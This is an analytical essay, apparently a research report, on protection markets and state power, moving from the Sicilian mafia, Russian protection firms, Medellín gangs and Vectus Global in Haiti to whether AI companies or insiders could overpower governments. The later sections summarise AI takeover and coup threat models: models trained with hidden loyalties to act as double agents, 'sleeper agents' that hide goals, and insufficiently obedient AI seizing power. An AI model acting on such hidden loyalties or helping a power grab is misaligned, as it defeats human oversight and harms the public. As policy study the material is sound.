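The mafia did lasting damage where it became established. An increase of one point on the scale lowered literacy in 1921 by about 10 percentage points and raised infant mortality by about 5. Elections also became much less competitive. But the mafia never replaced the Italian state. It was better placed to capture parts of a weak state than to build a new one, and it sold violence to local elites and delivered votes to politicians. As early as 1875, Diego Tajani, a former chief prosecutor in Palermo, called it "an instrument of local government".

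### Russian protection firms in the 1990s

Post-Soviet Russia was closer to Nozick's starting point, because many protectors competed for customers in the same cities. Volkov traces the protection business to 1987 and 1988, when private enterprise was beginning to grow. The police did little to protect the new entrepreneurs, many of whom avoided the police because their money came from illegal trade. Gangs of former boxers, wrestlers and weightlifters began to charge them for protection.

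At first the gangs only collected cash. Later they placed their own bookkeepers in businesses, recovered debts and guaranteed contracts, usually for 20–30% of the profits. Some bought shares and joined the board. Before a large deal, the two sides' protectors met, checked each other's reputations and exchanged guarantees. A feared name was valuable enough to license. One young man killed the director of a St Petersburg airport in return for $500 and the right to say he belonged to the Murmansk gang.

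In a survey from 1996–97, 53% of Russian entrepreneurs admitted that they regularly paid for protection. Some of this money went to companies that sold protection legally, which a law of March 1992 had allowed. By the end of 1997, Russia had about 10,200 of these companies, with 140,600 employees. Roughly half of the senior staff at the large ones came from the KGB or its successor. The companies competed with gangs partly on price. They charged 15–40% of a debt to recover it, while gangs usually took 50%.

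The Russian record gives Nozick some support. Gang wars damaged the businesses that paid the gangs, so protectors often settled disputes by talking. Unlike the lords in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, they did not waste all their gains on fighting. But customers had often agreed to pay because they were threatened, and no single agency came to dominate the market.

Volkov thought the legal protection firms could either hinder the state or help it. They had a hidden interest in preserving crime, because nobody would pay them if the danger disappeared, but their staff also had close ties to the government, which might help it regain control. The second effect seems to have prevailed. According to Marginal Revolution's *Violence and Economy Building* (2004), which discusses Volkov's later book, the more respectable protectors helped push out the gangs and opened the way for the state to reclaim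 its monopoly on force.

### Medellín's gangs

*Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) found that more police meant more rule by gangs in Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city. This conflicts with the evidence from Sicily and Russia, which suggests that protectors move in where the state is missing.

Medellín has a professional administration and plenty of tax revenue. It also has about 350 small gangs, called combos, which typically have 15 to 40 paid members and often control only a few blocks. Many of them punish thieves, settle quarrels and collect debts. The researchers interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. In 31% of the poor and middle-income neighbourhoods, residents said the combo responded to problems more often than the state did.

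The gangs' fees are fairly low. Among those who pay, the median fee is about $1 a week for households and $2 for businesses. The business fee is roughly 3% of profits, compared with about 6% for city taxes. Only 27% of businesses said the gang's fee was too high, while 54% said the same of city taxes. Gang leaders said they governed partly to protect their drug sales, because the police had less reason to visit a quiet street.

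To test this, the researchers used the borders created in 1987, when Medellín went from 6 districts to 16. Police stations and dispute offices served only their own district, so some blocks were now closer to their offices than neighbouring blocks across a new border were to theirs. The city's civilian security budget then grew over the following decades, from about $2 per resident in 1985 to more than $50. The researchers compared what had happened by 2019 on nearby blocks on either side of the new borders.

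Residents of blocks that were 400 metres closer to the state's offices reported 23% more governing by gangs and found the gangs 17% easier to reach. The effect seems to have come from places with the most potential for drug sales. Gangs did not respond to the state where that potential was low.

The comparison covers only 13 new borders. Nobody recorded where gangs operated before 1987, so the borders could have followed differences between gangs that no one can now check. But the paired blocks were similar in most other ways, and the result fits what the gang leaders said.

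*Gang rule*, a University of Chicago summary of the research, describes the problem as one of "semi-strong states", which can threaten gangs but cannot eliminate them. If AI only partly weakened a state, more policing might lead some gangs to govern more, at least where they had a valuable illegal business to protect.

Medellín also shows how hard it can be to tell a protection service from extortion. About half of the survey's respondents expected threats or assaults if someone refused to pay, while the other half thought the gang would just stop protecting that person. Only 46% agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without its combo, and some feared what might replace it.

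### Vectus Global in Haiti

The gangs in Medellín and the mafia in Sicily sold protection mainly to private customers, but in Haiti the government has hired a foreign company to fight for it. Erik Prince, who founded the American security firm Blackwater, told Reuters in August 2025 that his new company, Vectus Global, had a ten-year agreement with the Haitian government. He said the company would fight the gangs that controlled much of the capital and later help to tax goods entering from the Dominican Republic.

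Antenor (2026) reports in *Haiti, Erik Prince, and the Cost of Privatized Security* that the company had been supporting a government task force with armed drones since March 2025. Prince expected to retake the main roads within about a year. He said success would mean that people could drive from Port-au-Prince to Cap-Haïtien in an ordinary car without gangs stopping them. Antenor doubts that ordinary Haitians could do this in September 2026. On the night of 23 August, gangs attacked the mountain community of Kenscoff and killed at least 47 people.

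Vectus was still fighting in October 2026. Isenberg (2026), in *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs*, reposted a CNN report that put the number of drone strikes at more than 2,000. Morland (2026), in *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm*, reported that a senior American military adviser told Congress in July that US security officials were planning closer ties with the company. It is unclear whether Vectus has begun any work on border taxes.

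The tax role could give the company a stronger interest in peace. A contractor that earns money only while gangs remain dangerous has little reason to defeat them. If it also received a share of border revenue, it would gain from safe roads and more trade, much as HTS gained from its crossing at Bab al-Hawa. But a company that controlled both the drones and the customs money would be very hard for the government to dismiss. Vectus is not Haiti's ruler today, since it works for the government and has not defeated the gangs, but the arrangement described in 2025 would give it armed force and revenue, two of the things a ruler needs.

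### Paying for safety from AI attacks

Suppose a hospital pays an AI company to detect and stop attacks by AI agents. By Tilly's test, this is an ordinary purchase if the attacks come from people the company cannot control, but a racket if the company launches the attacks itself or threatens to when the hospital wants to cancel.

A company is harder to judge when the attackers are using its own model. If it blocks the attackers it finds but misses a few, it is like a locksmith whose tools sometimes reach burglars. If it could easily block most of them but holds back because attacks bring in customers, it is running something close to a racket, with the same interest in danger that Volkov saw in Russian protection firms.

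A company might instead have released a model that anyone can copy and run. The company helped to create the danger but can no longer control it. Selling a defence against that model seems closer to an ordinary sale, unless the company released the model to create demand for the defence. People might still reasonably want the company to pay for some of the damage.

The hospital may be unable to find out who is attacking it, because AI agents can hide where they come from. A shopkeeper in Medellín usually knows which gang collects the fee. It would still be useful to ask, as the Medellín survey did, what happens to customers who stop paying. If they only lose the service, they were probably buying protection. If attacks on former customers suddenly increase, investigators who do not work for the company and can inspect its records should look into it.

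A company that sells protection honestly could also become a ruler. To stop an attack, its defensive system may need permission to read a hospital's files and shut down its machines. The company could use the same access to lock the hospital out. Lawsuits and prison now discourage this, as they do for Brinks. If courts stopped working, the company could demand much more than its usual fee. The risk would be greater if most hospitals, banks and police forces used the same supplier. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has warned about this kind of dependence on one AI company. Russia's government could draw on former officers who still had ties to it, but a state that had replaced its officers with rented software might not have such people.

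Whether competition would help depends on how easily customers could leave. Hospitals that could change suppliers in a day, unlike the peasants in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, would push companies to compete on price. But a defence is only useful if it can beat current attacks, so companies might keep spending more on stronger models and pass the cost on to customers without making anyone safer.

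AI could make self-government easier because a software fix, once written, costs little to copy, so thousands of towns could share a defence that none could afford alone. Each town would still be tempted to let the others pay for it, and they would still need people or machines to deal with armed gangs.

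## The view that AI companies would rule

A company that protected hospitals and banks from AI attacks would have some power over its customers. If police forces and armies had to buy its protection too, the company would also have power over the state. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks this could happen quickly if AI speeds up its own development. A company has ruled a large country before. The English East India Company took over Bengal in the eighteenth century and later governed almost all of South Asia.

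### Cotra's argument

Cotra (2026) starts *Could a company overpower nations?* by arguing that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Models can already find flaws in important software, so developers have to use AI to find and fix those flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need AI to keep up with AI-run fraud, and police may need AI surveillance and drones to stop assassins who use drones. Eventually every army would depend on AI for protection from other armies.

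An army in that position could still choose its supplier. In June 2026, the AI systems of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of each other in ability, and Cotra considered ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. She expects that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months would become a much larger gap in ability. The leading company's AI might grow so strong that neither human institutions nor rival AI systems could defend against it, and people might have to rely on that same AI to protect them from it.

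The leading company could use this position in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the army after training it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, so that the government would in effect be employing double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Cotra thinks the decisive period would come around "AI research parity". She defines parity, in another post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, as the point when removing the AI systems would slow AI research more than removing the humans. She thinks there is "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead at that point would soon be vastly ahead.

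### What a lead of a few months is worth

This argument depends on how much faster research now moves than it did at the old human pace. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one six months behind the other. The leader's advantage, measured in years of progress at the old pace, is half a year multiplied by the speedup.

| Speed of research, compared with the old pace | What a six-month lead is worth |
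|---|---|
| Same speed | 6 months of progress |
| 10 times faster | 5 years |
| 200 times faster | 100 years |

Cotra says on Planned Obsolescence that a six-month lead in AI might become a lead of centuries in weapons technology, which would require research to move hundreds of times faster than it used to. People who hold what she calls the fast view expect AI that fully automates AI research to become superhuman within months, and then quickly invent things that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also has to automate chip factories and the rest of its supply chain, so the same change takes years. Many sceptics expect AI to make research only modestly faster, in which case the leading company would have little more than a better product.

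A company six months behind the leader will reach the leader's present level in six months, so the leader has to use that time to do something that others cannot undo, such as building weapons or becoming impossible to replace. But on the fast view, physical technology improves little while AI is improving itself. For some months, then, a company could have very advanced software but no new weapons, and a government that understood what was happening could still step in.

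### Cotra's remedies

One way to prevent this would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra sees two problems with that. A close race gives each company less time to make its AI safe, and nobody could easily arrange for the companies to stay level. She is more interested in two rules:

- Companies would have to offer for sale any model that they use internally.
- Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and have internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them to do otherwise.

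An outside body would have to check that companies complied with both.

The sales rule would stop a company from keeping its best model secret, but not from using that model far more than anyone else. If the company reserved 90% of its chips for its own work, its customers could not keep up. The rule would also make the strongest models available to anyone who could pay, including criminals.

The rule about obeying the law seems more important, because it deals directly with the danger of double agents. But it protects people only as well as the law does, and a rich company can lobby to change the law. Both rules also need a government that can enforce them, so they would be of little use to a state that adopted them after losing control.

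### Bremmer on technology firms as sovereigns

The political scientist Ian Bremmer thinks technology companies already hold some of the power of states. In 2021 he described a "technopolar moment", in which a handful of firms rival states for influence. *Technopolarity* (2023), published by Eurasia Group, the consultancy he founded, argued that these firms set rules in digital space much as governments do on land.

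His best example is Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. It kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. Ukraine later asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that it could attack Russian ships with submarine drones. Musk, who held no public office, refused, making a decision that would normally belong to a president or defence minister.

Bremmer has since changed his argument. In May 2025, he wrote in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that some technology leaders had stopped trying to escape the state and were trying to capture it. He feared a "hybrid Leviathan" in which public institutions serve a small technology elite. China, he wrote, had gone the other way, with firms that serve the Communist Party. By August 2026, in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat*, he was complaining that almost nobody was governing AI.

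"Sovereignty" is too strong a word for most of this. Musk could withhold a service, but he could not tax Ukrainians, try them in court or stop them from buying another service if one existed, so he was not sovereign under Weber's definition. His role in Washington was also less secure than it looked. He left the government at the end of May 2025, and within days President Trump threatened to cancel his companies' federal contracts. Bremmer's newer argument is more convincing than his older one, because a company that works through a state can use the state's police and courts and does not need its own.

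### The East India Company in Bengal

*Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) compares SpaceX with the East India Company. According to the paper, the charter that Elizabeth I granted the company in 1600 let it make treaties, govern territory, administer justice and wage war. For its first 150 years, the company mostly traded from coastal settlements and made deals with the Mughal emperors, whom it was far too weak to fight. It began to rely on its own armies as Mughal power declined in the eighteenth century.

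In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, captured the company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a company officer, retook it and then plotted with Bengal's leading bankers and with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders. At Plassey on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 troops against an army of perhaps 50,000, but most of that army stood aside. The company then made Mir Jafar the ruler, in return for large payments.

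After the company won again at Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted it the right in 1765 to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which had roughly 20 million people, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. Clive told the directors in London to expect about 25 million rupees a year. The army and administration would cost 6 million, the local ruler's allowance 4.2 million and the emperor's tribute 2.6 million. That would leave the company a profit of 12.2 million rupees, or about £1.65 million, which was nearly half the tax revenue.

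The rains then failed, and famine spread through Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought at least a third of the people had died. Some modern historians put the toll much lower, at one or two million. Hastings reported that the company's net tax collections in 1771 were higher than in 1768, before the famine.

Olson's theory would not lead us to expect this, because a stationary bandit should go easy on starving taxpayers so that they live to pay next year. The company had settled in Bengal, but its officials hoped to make a fortune and go home, and its shareholders could sell whenever they liked. Individually, many of them had the incentives of roving bandits. An AI company's executives and investors might also be able to cash out before the damage became clear.

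The company soon ran short of money itself. It had agreed in 1767 to pay the British government £400,000 a year, and it raised its dividend to 12.5% in 1771. Meanwhile, its military costs rose well beyond Clive's estimate. A banking crisis in 1772 made it hard to borrow, and the company had to ask the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and limited its dividends until it repaid the loan. The Tea Act of the same year, which Talking Points Memo describes as a bailout, helped the company sell its surplus tea in America and led to the Boston Tea Party.

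Parliament wanted control in return. In 1773 it created a governor-general and council for Bengal and set up a royal court in Calcutta. In 1784 it gave a board of ministers power over the company's political and military decisions. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and on trade with China in 1833. The company's Indian soldiers began a revolt in 1857, and the following year the Crown took over the government of India.

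The company lost despite having a large army and many political allies. At its peak its army had more than 200,000 men, twice the size of England's forces, according to a Common Dreams article on the historian William Dalrymple's comparison of the company with technology firms. Almost one in four members of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned shares in the company or took a salary from it, according to The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026). But its army was in India, while its directors, its creditors and the legislature that could rewrite its charter were in London.

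### Why company-states rose and fell

Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, use the term company-state for a chartered company with sovereign powers such as raising armies, taxing and making treaties. They argue that European rulers around 1600 wanted overseas trade and territory but could not afford the ships, soldiers and officials, so they gave companies a monopoly and let them bear the cost. Phillips and Sharman make the same case in their book, *Outsourcing Empire*.

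Company-states then did better than their competitors for several reasons. They had their own forces, so they did not have to pay others for protection, and they could attack other traders. Phillips and Sharman call this "something of a protection racket". Their permanent capital let them survive a bad year and plan far ahead, whereas merchants had previously pooled money for one voyage at a time. They also managed distant staff better. Portuguese officials served three-year terms and often diverted royal income to themselves. The East India Company let its employees own shares and trade on their own account, so many of them gained when it did. This suited a trading company, but it became dangerous once those employees controlled a province's taxes.

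The kings of France, Portugal and Denmark tried to copy the model but would not give up control, so investors stayed away. French company shares were so unattractive that nobles could buy them to settle fines.

The company-states ended because their wars and territories became too expensive and because states no longer needed them. The Dutch East India Company spent more on governing than it earned from trade for most of the eighteenth century and was bankrupt by 1800. Meanwhile, states became better at ruling distant places themselves, through salaried officials they chose by examination. When European governments revived company-states in Africa and the Pacific in the late nineteenth century, the new companies either folded quickly or lost money.

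AI could change both of these. If AI made it much cheaper to collect taxes and keep order, a company might be able to govern at a profit where the Dutch could not. Governments might also find it harder to catch up. A state could learn to run a civil service, but according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the leading labs have most of the ability to build new AI models and most of the knowledge of their weaknesses. But a government can hire researchers or force a lab to cooperate, and it doesn't have to send anyone overseas to do so.

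### The East India Company and an AI company compared

| | East India Company at its height | Leading AI company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | More than 200,000 soldiers | None of its own, though some companies sell to armies |
| Territory | Almost all of South Asia | Offices and data centres on land that states control |
| Revenue | Taxes and trade | Sales and money from investors |
| Legal personality | A charter with the right to tax, judge and wage war | An ordinary corporation with no sovereign powers |
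| Staff | British officials and mostly Indian soldiers | Engineers who can resign, and AI systems that it trains |
| What it needs from its home state | Its charter, credit and a market in London | Corporate law, electricity and access to chips |

The AI company is weaker than the East India Company on nearly every row. The East India Company could send soldiers to collect what people owed it, whereas an AI company's customers can stop paying. The AI company's market value may make it look richer, but that value is what investors would pay for the company, and it could fall quickly. The combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX was approaching $4 trillion in June 2026, about the size of India's economy, according to Daily Maverick (2026).

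Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) explains that OpenAI's parent, a non-profit foundation, appoints the whole board of the business under an agreement with California's attorney general. The East India Company ruled Bengal without that sort of agreement, so OpenAI's legal position is also weaker than the East India Company's was.

Staff are the exception. The East India Company depended on soldiers who eventually turned against it. If an AI company could train its systems to be reliably loyal, it could avoid that problem and would need far fewer people, which is why Cotra's rule about training matters so much. But it is far from certain that a company could train such loyalty. Cotra herself warns that training could lead AI systems to undermine human control, and a system that turned against a government might also turn against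 the company that made it.

### The state can seize the company

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks a government would never let an AI company get as far as Cotra fears. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written in March 2026 during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, he argues that the side with military force would prevail. If AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, the United States could not tolerate a private company claiming the final say over its use. The company would have to accept a subordinate position, or the government would destroy it or remove its chief executive.

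A government would not necessarily need soldiers for this. Thompson points out that Anthropic runs its models on computers belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have military contracts, and that an order cutting it off from them would be devastating. He also notes that the Pentagon's order against Anthropic seemed to go further than the law allowed, but the law may not protect a company in time. The blogger Sergey argues in *Questioning Power* that if an illegal raid paralysed a company for three years, it would drop out of the AI race even if it later won in court. Some people would prefer public ownership, as Schneier and Sanders (2026) do in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

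Thompson's objection works well against the idea that today's companies are sovereign. The East India Company's history supports it, since Parliament took control of a company with an army larger than Britain's. But Thompson is describing a government that sees the danger, is willing to act and can do so without the company's help. If any of these conditions were missing, Cotra's argument could still hold.

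### When Cotra's argument would survive

If AI progress were fast enough, a company could go from a modest lead to an overwhelming one before the government understood the danger. The company would still have to turn its software into physical power, and people disagree about how soon that could happen. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could keep itself going without people. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. Until then, a company would need electricians and chip-factory workers, who could refuse to help it.

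A more plausible danger is that the government could no longer act without the company. Suppose the police and army ran on one company's AI, had no substitute and had let most of their human staff go. A minister who ordered them to seize the company would be relying on systems that its chief executive might control. Siraj ud-Daulah had far more men than Clive at Plassey, but many of them did not fight, and he lost. To avoid this, a state would need to keep some forces that worked without the company's AI, or buy from several suppliers whose systems would not all fail together. Models that anyone can copy and run would also help, provided they were not too far behind the best ones.

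A government might also be able to restrain an AI company but not want to. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that states hesitate to restrain their national champions when they are competing with other states. SpaceX launched close to 80% of the mass sent into orbit worldwide in 2025, so a US government that crippled it would also cripple its own space programme. Marcuzzi and Terzi think reform usually comes only after a crisis, which fits the case of the East India Company, since Parliament acted decisively when the company needed a loan. An AI company that stayed profitable might avoid such a crisis for longer, especially if it spent heavily on politics. The Star reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single Democratic congressional primary in New York.

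If the state had already collapsed, it could neither seize an AI company nor protect it. The company would need guards for its data centres and power lines, and it would still have to import chips. It would have to become an armed group or a protection seller itself, after others had already done so. An AI company would do better under a state that could still keep the electricity on but depended too heavily on the company to challenge it. The company could then take control of the state without abolishing its government.

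An AI company could also rule a country other than its own. The East India Company took over Bengal, a province of the declining Mughal Empire, while the British government protected it from European rivals. A modern company might similarly run a weak country's tax office, police software and border drones, with the backing of a powerful home government. It would have to be stronger than the local government and useful enough to its own, but not stronger than the United States or China.

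## The view that existing governments, or factions inside them, would keep control

Existing governments might stay in charge. They already have territory, laws, armies and the recognition of other governments, all of which a bandit, a security firm or an AI company would have to acquire. Even the East India Company, with its 200,000 soldiers, ended up under Parliament's control. But a president, a general or the head of an AI company might use AI to seize control of the state from the inside, keeping its army and tax office intact.

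### How states took back force from private hands

European governments licensed private violence for centuries before they suppressed it, as the political scientist Janice Thomson describes in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994). Rulers hired foreign regiments, chartered trading companies with their own armies, and licensed privateers, private ships that captured enemy merchant vessels and kept much of what they took. Britain hired about 30,000 German soldiers to fight in the American War of Independence. Private force was cheap, and a ruler could share the loot from a successful raid but deny involvement in one that caused a diplomatic crisis.

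Thomson argues that rulers stopped using privateers and private soldiers because they kept getting them into trouble. Privateers lost their licences when a war ended but kept their ships, and many became pirates who robbed even their former sponsors' merchants. Private soldiers could draw their home country into a foreign war. In 1793 the French envoy Edmond-Charles Genêt recruited Americans and armed ships in American ports to attack Britain, with which the United States was at peace. Congress responded in 1794 by banning people on American soil from enlisting for a foreign power or arming ships for one. Britain passed a similar law in 1819, and in 1856 the main European powers agreed to abolish privateering.

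Governments also put pressure on each other. Once a state claimed to control all violence from its territory, its neighbours could hold it responsible for any attack that started there.

Governments might similarly let companies use AI to run armed drones or hack foreign enemies, then ban the practice after the companies started fights nobody in government wanted. But the states in Thomson's history were building permanent navies and collecting more tax while they suppressed private force, and a state weakened by AI might be unable to do either. The suppression of private force also hasn't lasted everywhere, as Haiti's agreement with Vectus Global shows. The history is good evidence that strong states can take force back from private hands, but it is weaker evidence about what weak states can do.

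### States that survive on recognition

A weak government can also survive because other governments still recognise it. Somalia had no working central government for most of the 1990s but kept its seat at the United Nations. Somaliland, in the north, declared independence in 1991, set up its own police and currency, and held elections, yet no UN member recognised it for more than thirty years.

*Statehood Without Capacity* treats recognition and capacity as two quantities that can grow separately. A state gains recognition mostly from outside, through diplomatic support and membership of international bodies. It builds capacity internally, as its government learns to control force, collect taxes, administer its territory and run courts that people trust. The paper calls a country a nominal state when it has enough recognition for foreign governments to take its claims seriously but too little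 capacity to sustain itself.

The paper uses a model of two factions to explain why this can last. The factions unite under one government only if both agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a united country would produce 10 and each faction would get 5, while a divided country produces 6 and each gets 3. Both would rather unite. Now suppose that each faction also receives 2.5 in foreign aid and bribes for as long as the country stays divided. Each now gets 5.5 and prefers division, although the country produces 4 less. Aid given on these terms has this effect even if the donors have good intentions. A faction may also refuse to unite because it fears what its rivals would do once it had given up its fighters.

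The paper's main example is Palestine, which it finds has strong diplomatic support but divided authority and a dependence on foreign money. But Israel's control over borders and much of the tax revenue would limit any Palestinian government, so the case can't show how much the factions' own choices matter.

If AI weakened states, many governments would probably survive in name because other countries still recognized them. They could still borrow abroad, sign treaties and buy AI systems that most companies would refuse to sell to a militia. Some might use these advantages to rebuild. Others might depend on foreign support indefinitely while each of their factions used rented drones and tax software to control its own area.

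### Seizing a state from the inside

A strong state is hard to defeat from outside, which makes it more valuable to anyone who can take it over from within. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. The argument is about AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It rests on three risk factors.

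AI workers could be loyal to a single person. Suppose a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. Its developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when they conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order. A popular president could also fill government offices with AI systems that put presidential instructions first and barely check whether those instructions are legal.

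AI systems could also have secret loyalties, like Cotra's double agents. A chief executive could replace an AI company's staff with obedient AI systems and tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on until it reached the army's systems. Researchers have built AI "sleeper agents", which hide a goal until they can act on it, to show that something like this is possible.

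The remaining risk is that a few people keep the best AI for themselves. Forethought estimates that one project could run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. The estimate assumes that AI would use computing power as efficiently as a human brain does. Plotters could use these systems to design weapons, hack into the army's robots or find loopholes in the constitution. They would not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

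A coup could happen whether or not developers learn to make AI reliably obedient. A plotter could exploit obedient AI systems, but systems that are not reliably obedient might also help a plotter seize power and then take it for themselves.

### The people a coup needs

Until now, coup plotters have needed many people to cooperate. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Senior officials refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up within five days. In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry joined a coup in Moscow. But the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

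This check often fails. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. But plotters still have to recruit people, any of whom might refuse or talk. Suppose each recruit has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, whatever the others do. A plotter who needs 100 recruits has less than a 1% chance of keeping the secret. With 20 recruits, the chance is 36%. If obedient machines did the work of 97 of the original 100, leaving only three recruits, the chance would be 86%.

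AI would also weaken resistance after a coup. A general strike would do little harm to a ruler whose offices and factories ran on AI. The ruler could also replace the allies who helped in the coup, so they would lose the influence that a dictator's supporters usually have.

AI soldiers might instead be a better check on a coup than human ones. If developers successfully trained them to refuse illegal orders, a plotter could not bribe them or threaten their families. But copies of the same model tend to make the same decision, so 100 of them might all obey an order to fire on parliament, whereas a few of 100 human officers would probably refuse.

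No army has yet replaced its soldiers with robots, so anyone planning a coup today would still need a lot of people. Forethought recommends putting safeguards in place before that changes. They roughly match the three risk factors:

| Risk factor | What AI developers should do | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one person | Train models to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | Buy military AI from several suppliers, and let nobody direct enough of it to stage a coup |
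| Secret loyalties | Audit models, training data and code, and secure them even against senior executives | Give both the executive and the legislature enough technical expertise to oversee AI projects |
| A few people with exclusive access | Share capabilities with several independent groups, and disclose how they use computing power | Avoid a single central AI project unless other risks make it necessary |

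One weakness of these safeguards is that the people they restrain are often the people who would have to adopt them. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but thinks some would be hard for one person to undo. Leaders might also support them now, while none of them can be sure who would win a struggle for power. Sharing capabilities with more groups also gives criminals and foreign spies more places to steal them from.

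### AI companies inside the security state

A government and its AI companies might become so closely connected that it would be hard to say which was in charge. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how this could happen. In this scenario, governments that fear foreign rivals and badly need economic growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up much of the economy, including energy and logistics firms. Because their technology also affects national security, they become public-private partnerships inside the security state. Governments have usually taken control of factories only during major wars, as when Henry Ford's plants switched from cars to bombers, but AI has obvious military uses in peacetime too.

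The resulting organisation could punish a whole country by cutting off its AI, which would have an effect like a national strike. It would also have less reason to listen to the public if it no longer needed workers. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic. It depends on the leading companies staying well ahead of their competitors, because customers who could switch to a cheap alternative would have little to fear from a cut-off.

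*AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a human mind can, could make the state too strong or too weak. It starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which freedom survives only while the state and society are each strong enough to check the other. AGI could give a government so much power to watch and control people that it became a "despotic Leviathan", or strengthen private groups so much that the state lost its legitimacy and became an "absent Leviathan".

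Bullock and colleagues trace these dangers through three changes in government. Software could make decisions that officials now make with some discretion, such as whether to accept a late benefits claim. Whole agencies could become automated systems, giving more influence to the people who design the software and less to staff who meet the public. AI could also change how citizens tell a government what they want. To keep a country inside the corridor, they recommend technical safeguards, human oversight with real authority, and adaptable rules.

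Automating officials could make a state both more efficient and more dangerous. A program cannot be bribed, but it would also carry out unjust orders that human officials might quietly ignore, as some did during the Kapp Putsch of 1920. If a country's police could watch everyone but its ministers could not govern without a private supplier, the state would be outside the corridor on both sides, too strong for society to control and too weak to govern independently.

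### Who could compel whom in 2026

The US government showed in 2026 that it could stop an AI company from selling its best product. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for everyone that night, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a secret letter in effect withdrew a technology worldwide, even though the law does not clearly treat answering a foreigner's prompt as an export. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 30 June, after two weeks of work with the government, according to Bove (2026).

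On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said that the government had asked it to limit the release. An executive order earlier that month had stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government had created such a system anyway, without a law from Congress. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's explanation supports much of its account. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the government still had not published its framework for new models in mid-October.

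This secrecy could help a faction inside the government. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party. That would be a mild form of the exclusive access that worries Forethought, and it would not require a coup.

The courts have only partly restrained the government. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over the company's concern that the military might use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different rule, by two votes to one. The majority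 accepted that the Pentagon had reason to fear Anthropic might alter its model so that it would not do military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Both sides had a point. An army takes a serious risk if a supplier can secretly change how the army's AI behaves. But a supplier that refuses some uses may be one of the few obstacles to a president who wants AI that will obey any order.

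These disputes support Thompson's view that a government can put heavy pressure on an AI company without sending soldiers. They do not show what would happen if a company refused, because Anthropic complied with the June order at once. The Pentagon could also replace Anthropic's models because OpenAI had agreed to supply it, an option that a government dependent on one company would not have.

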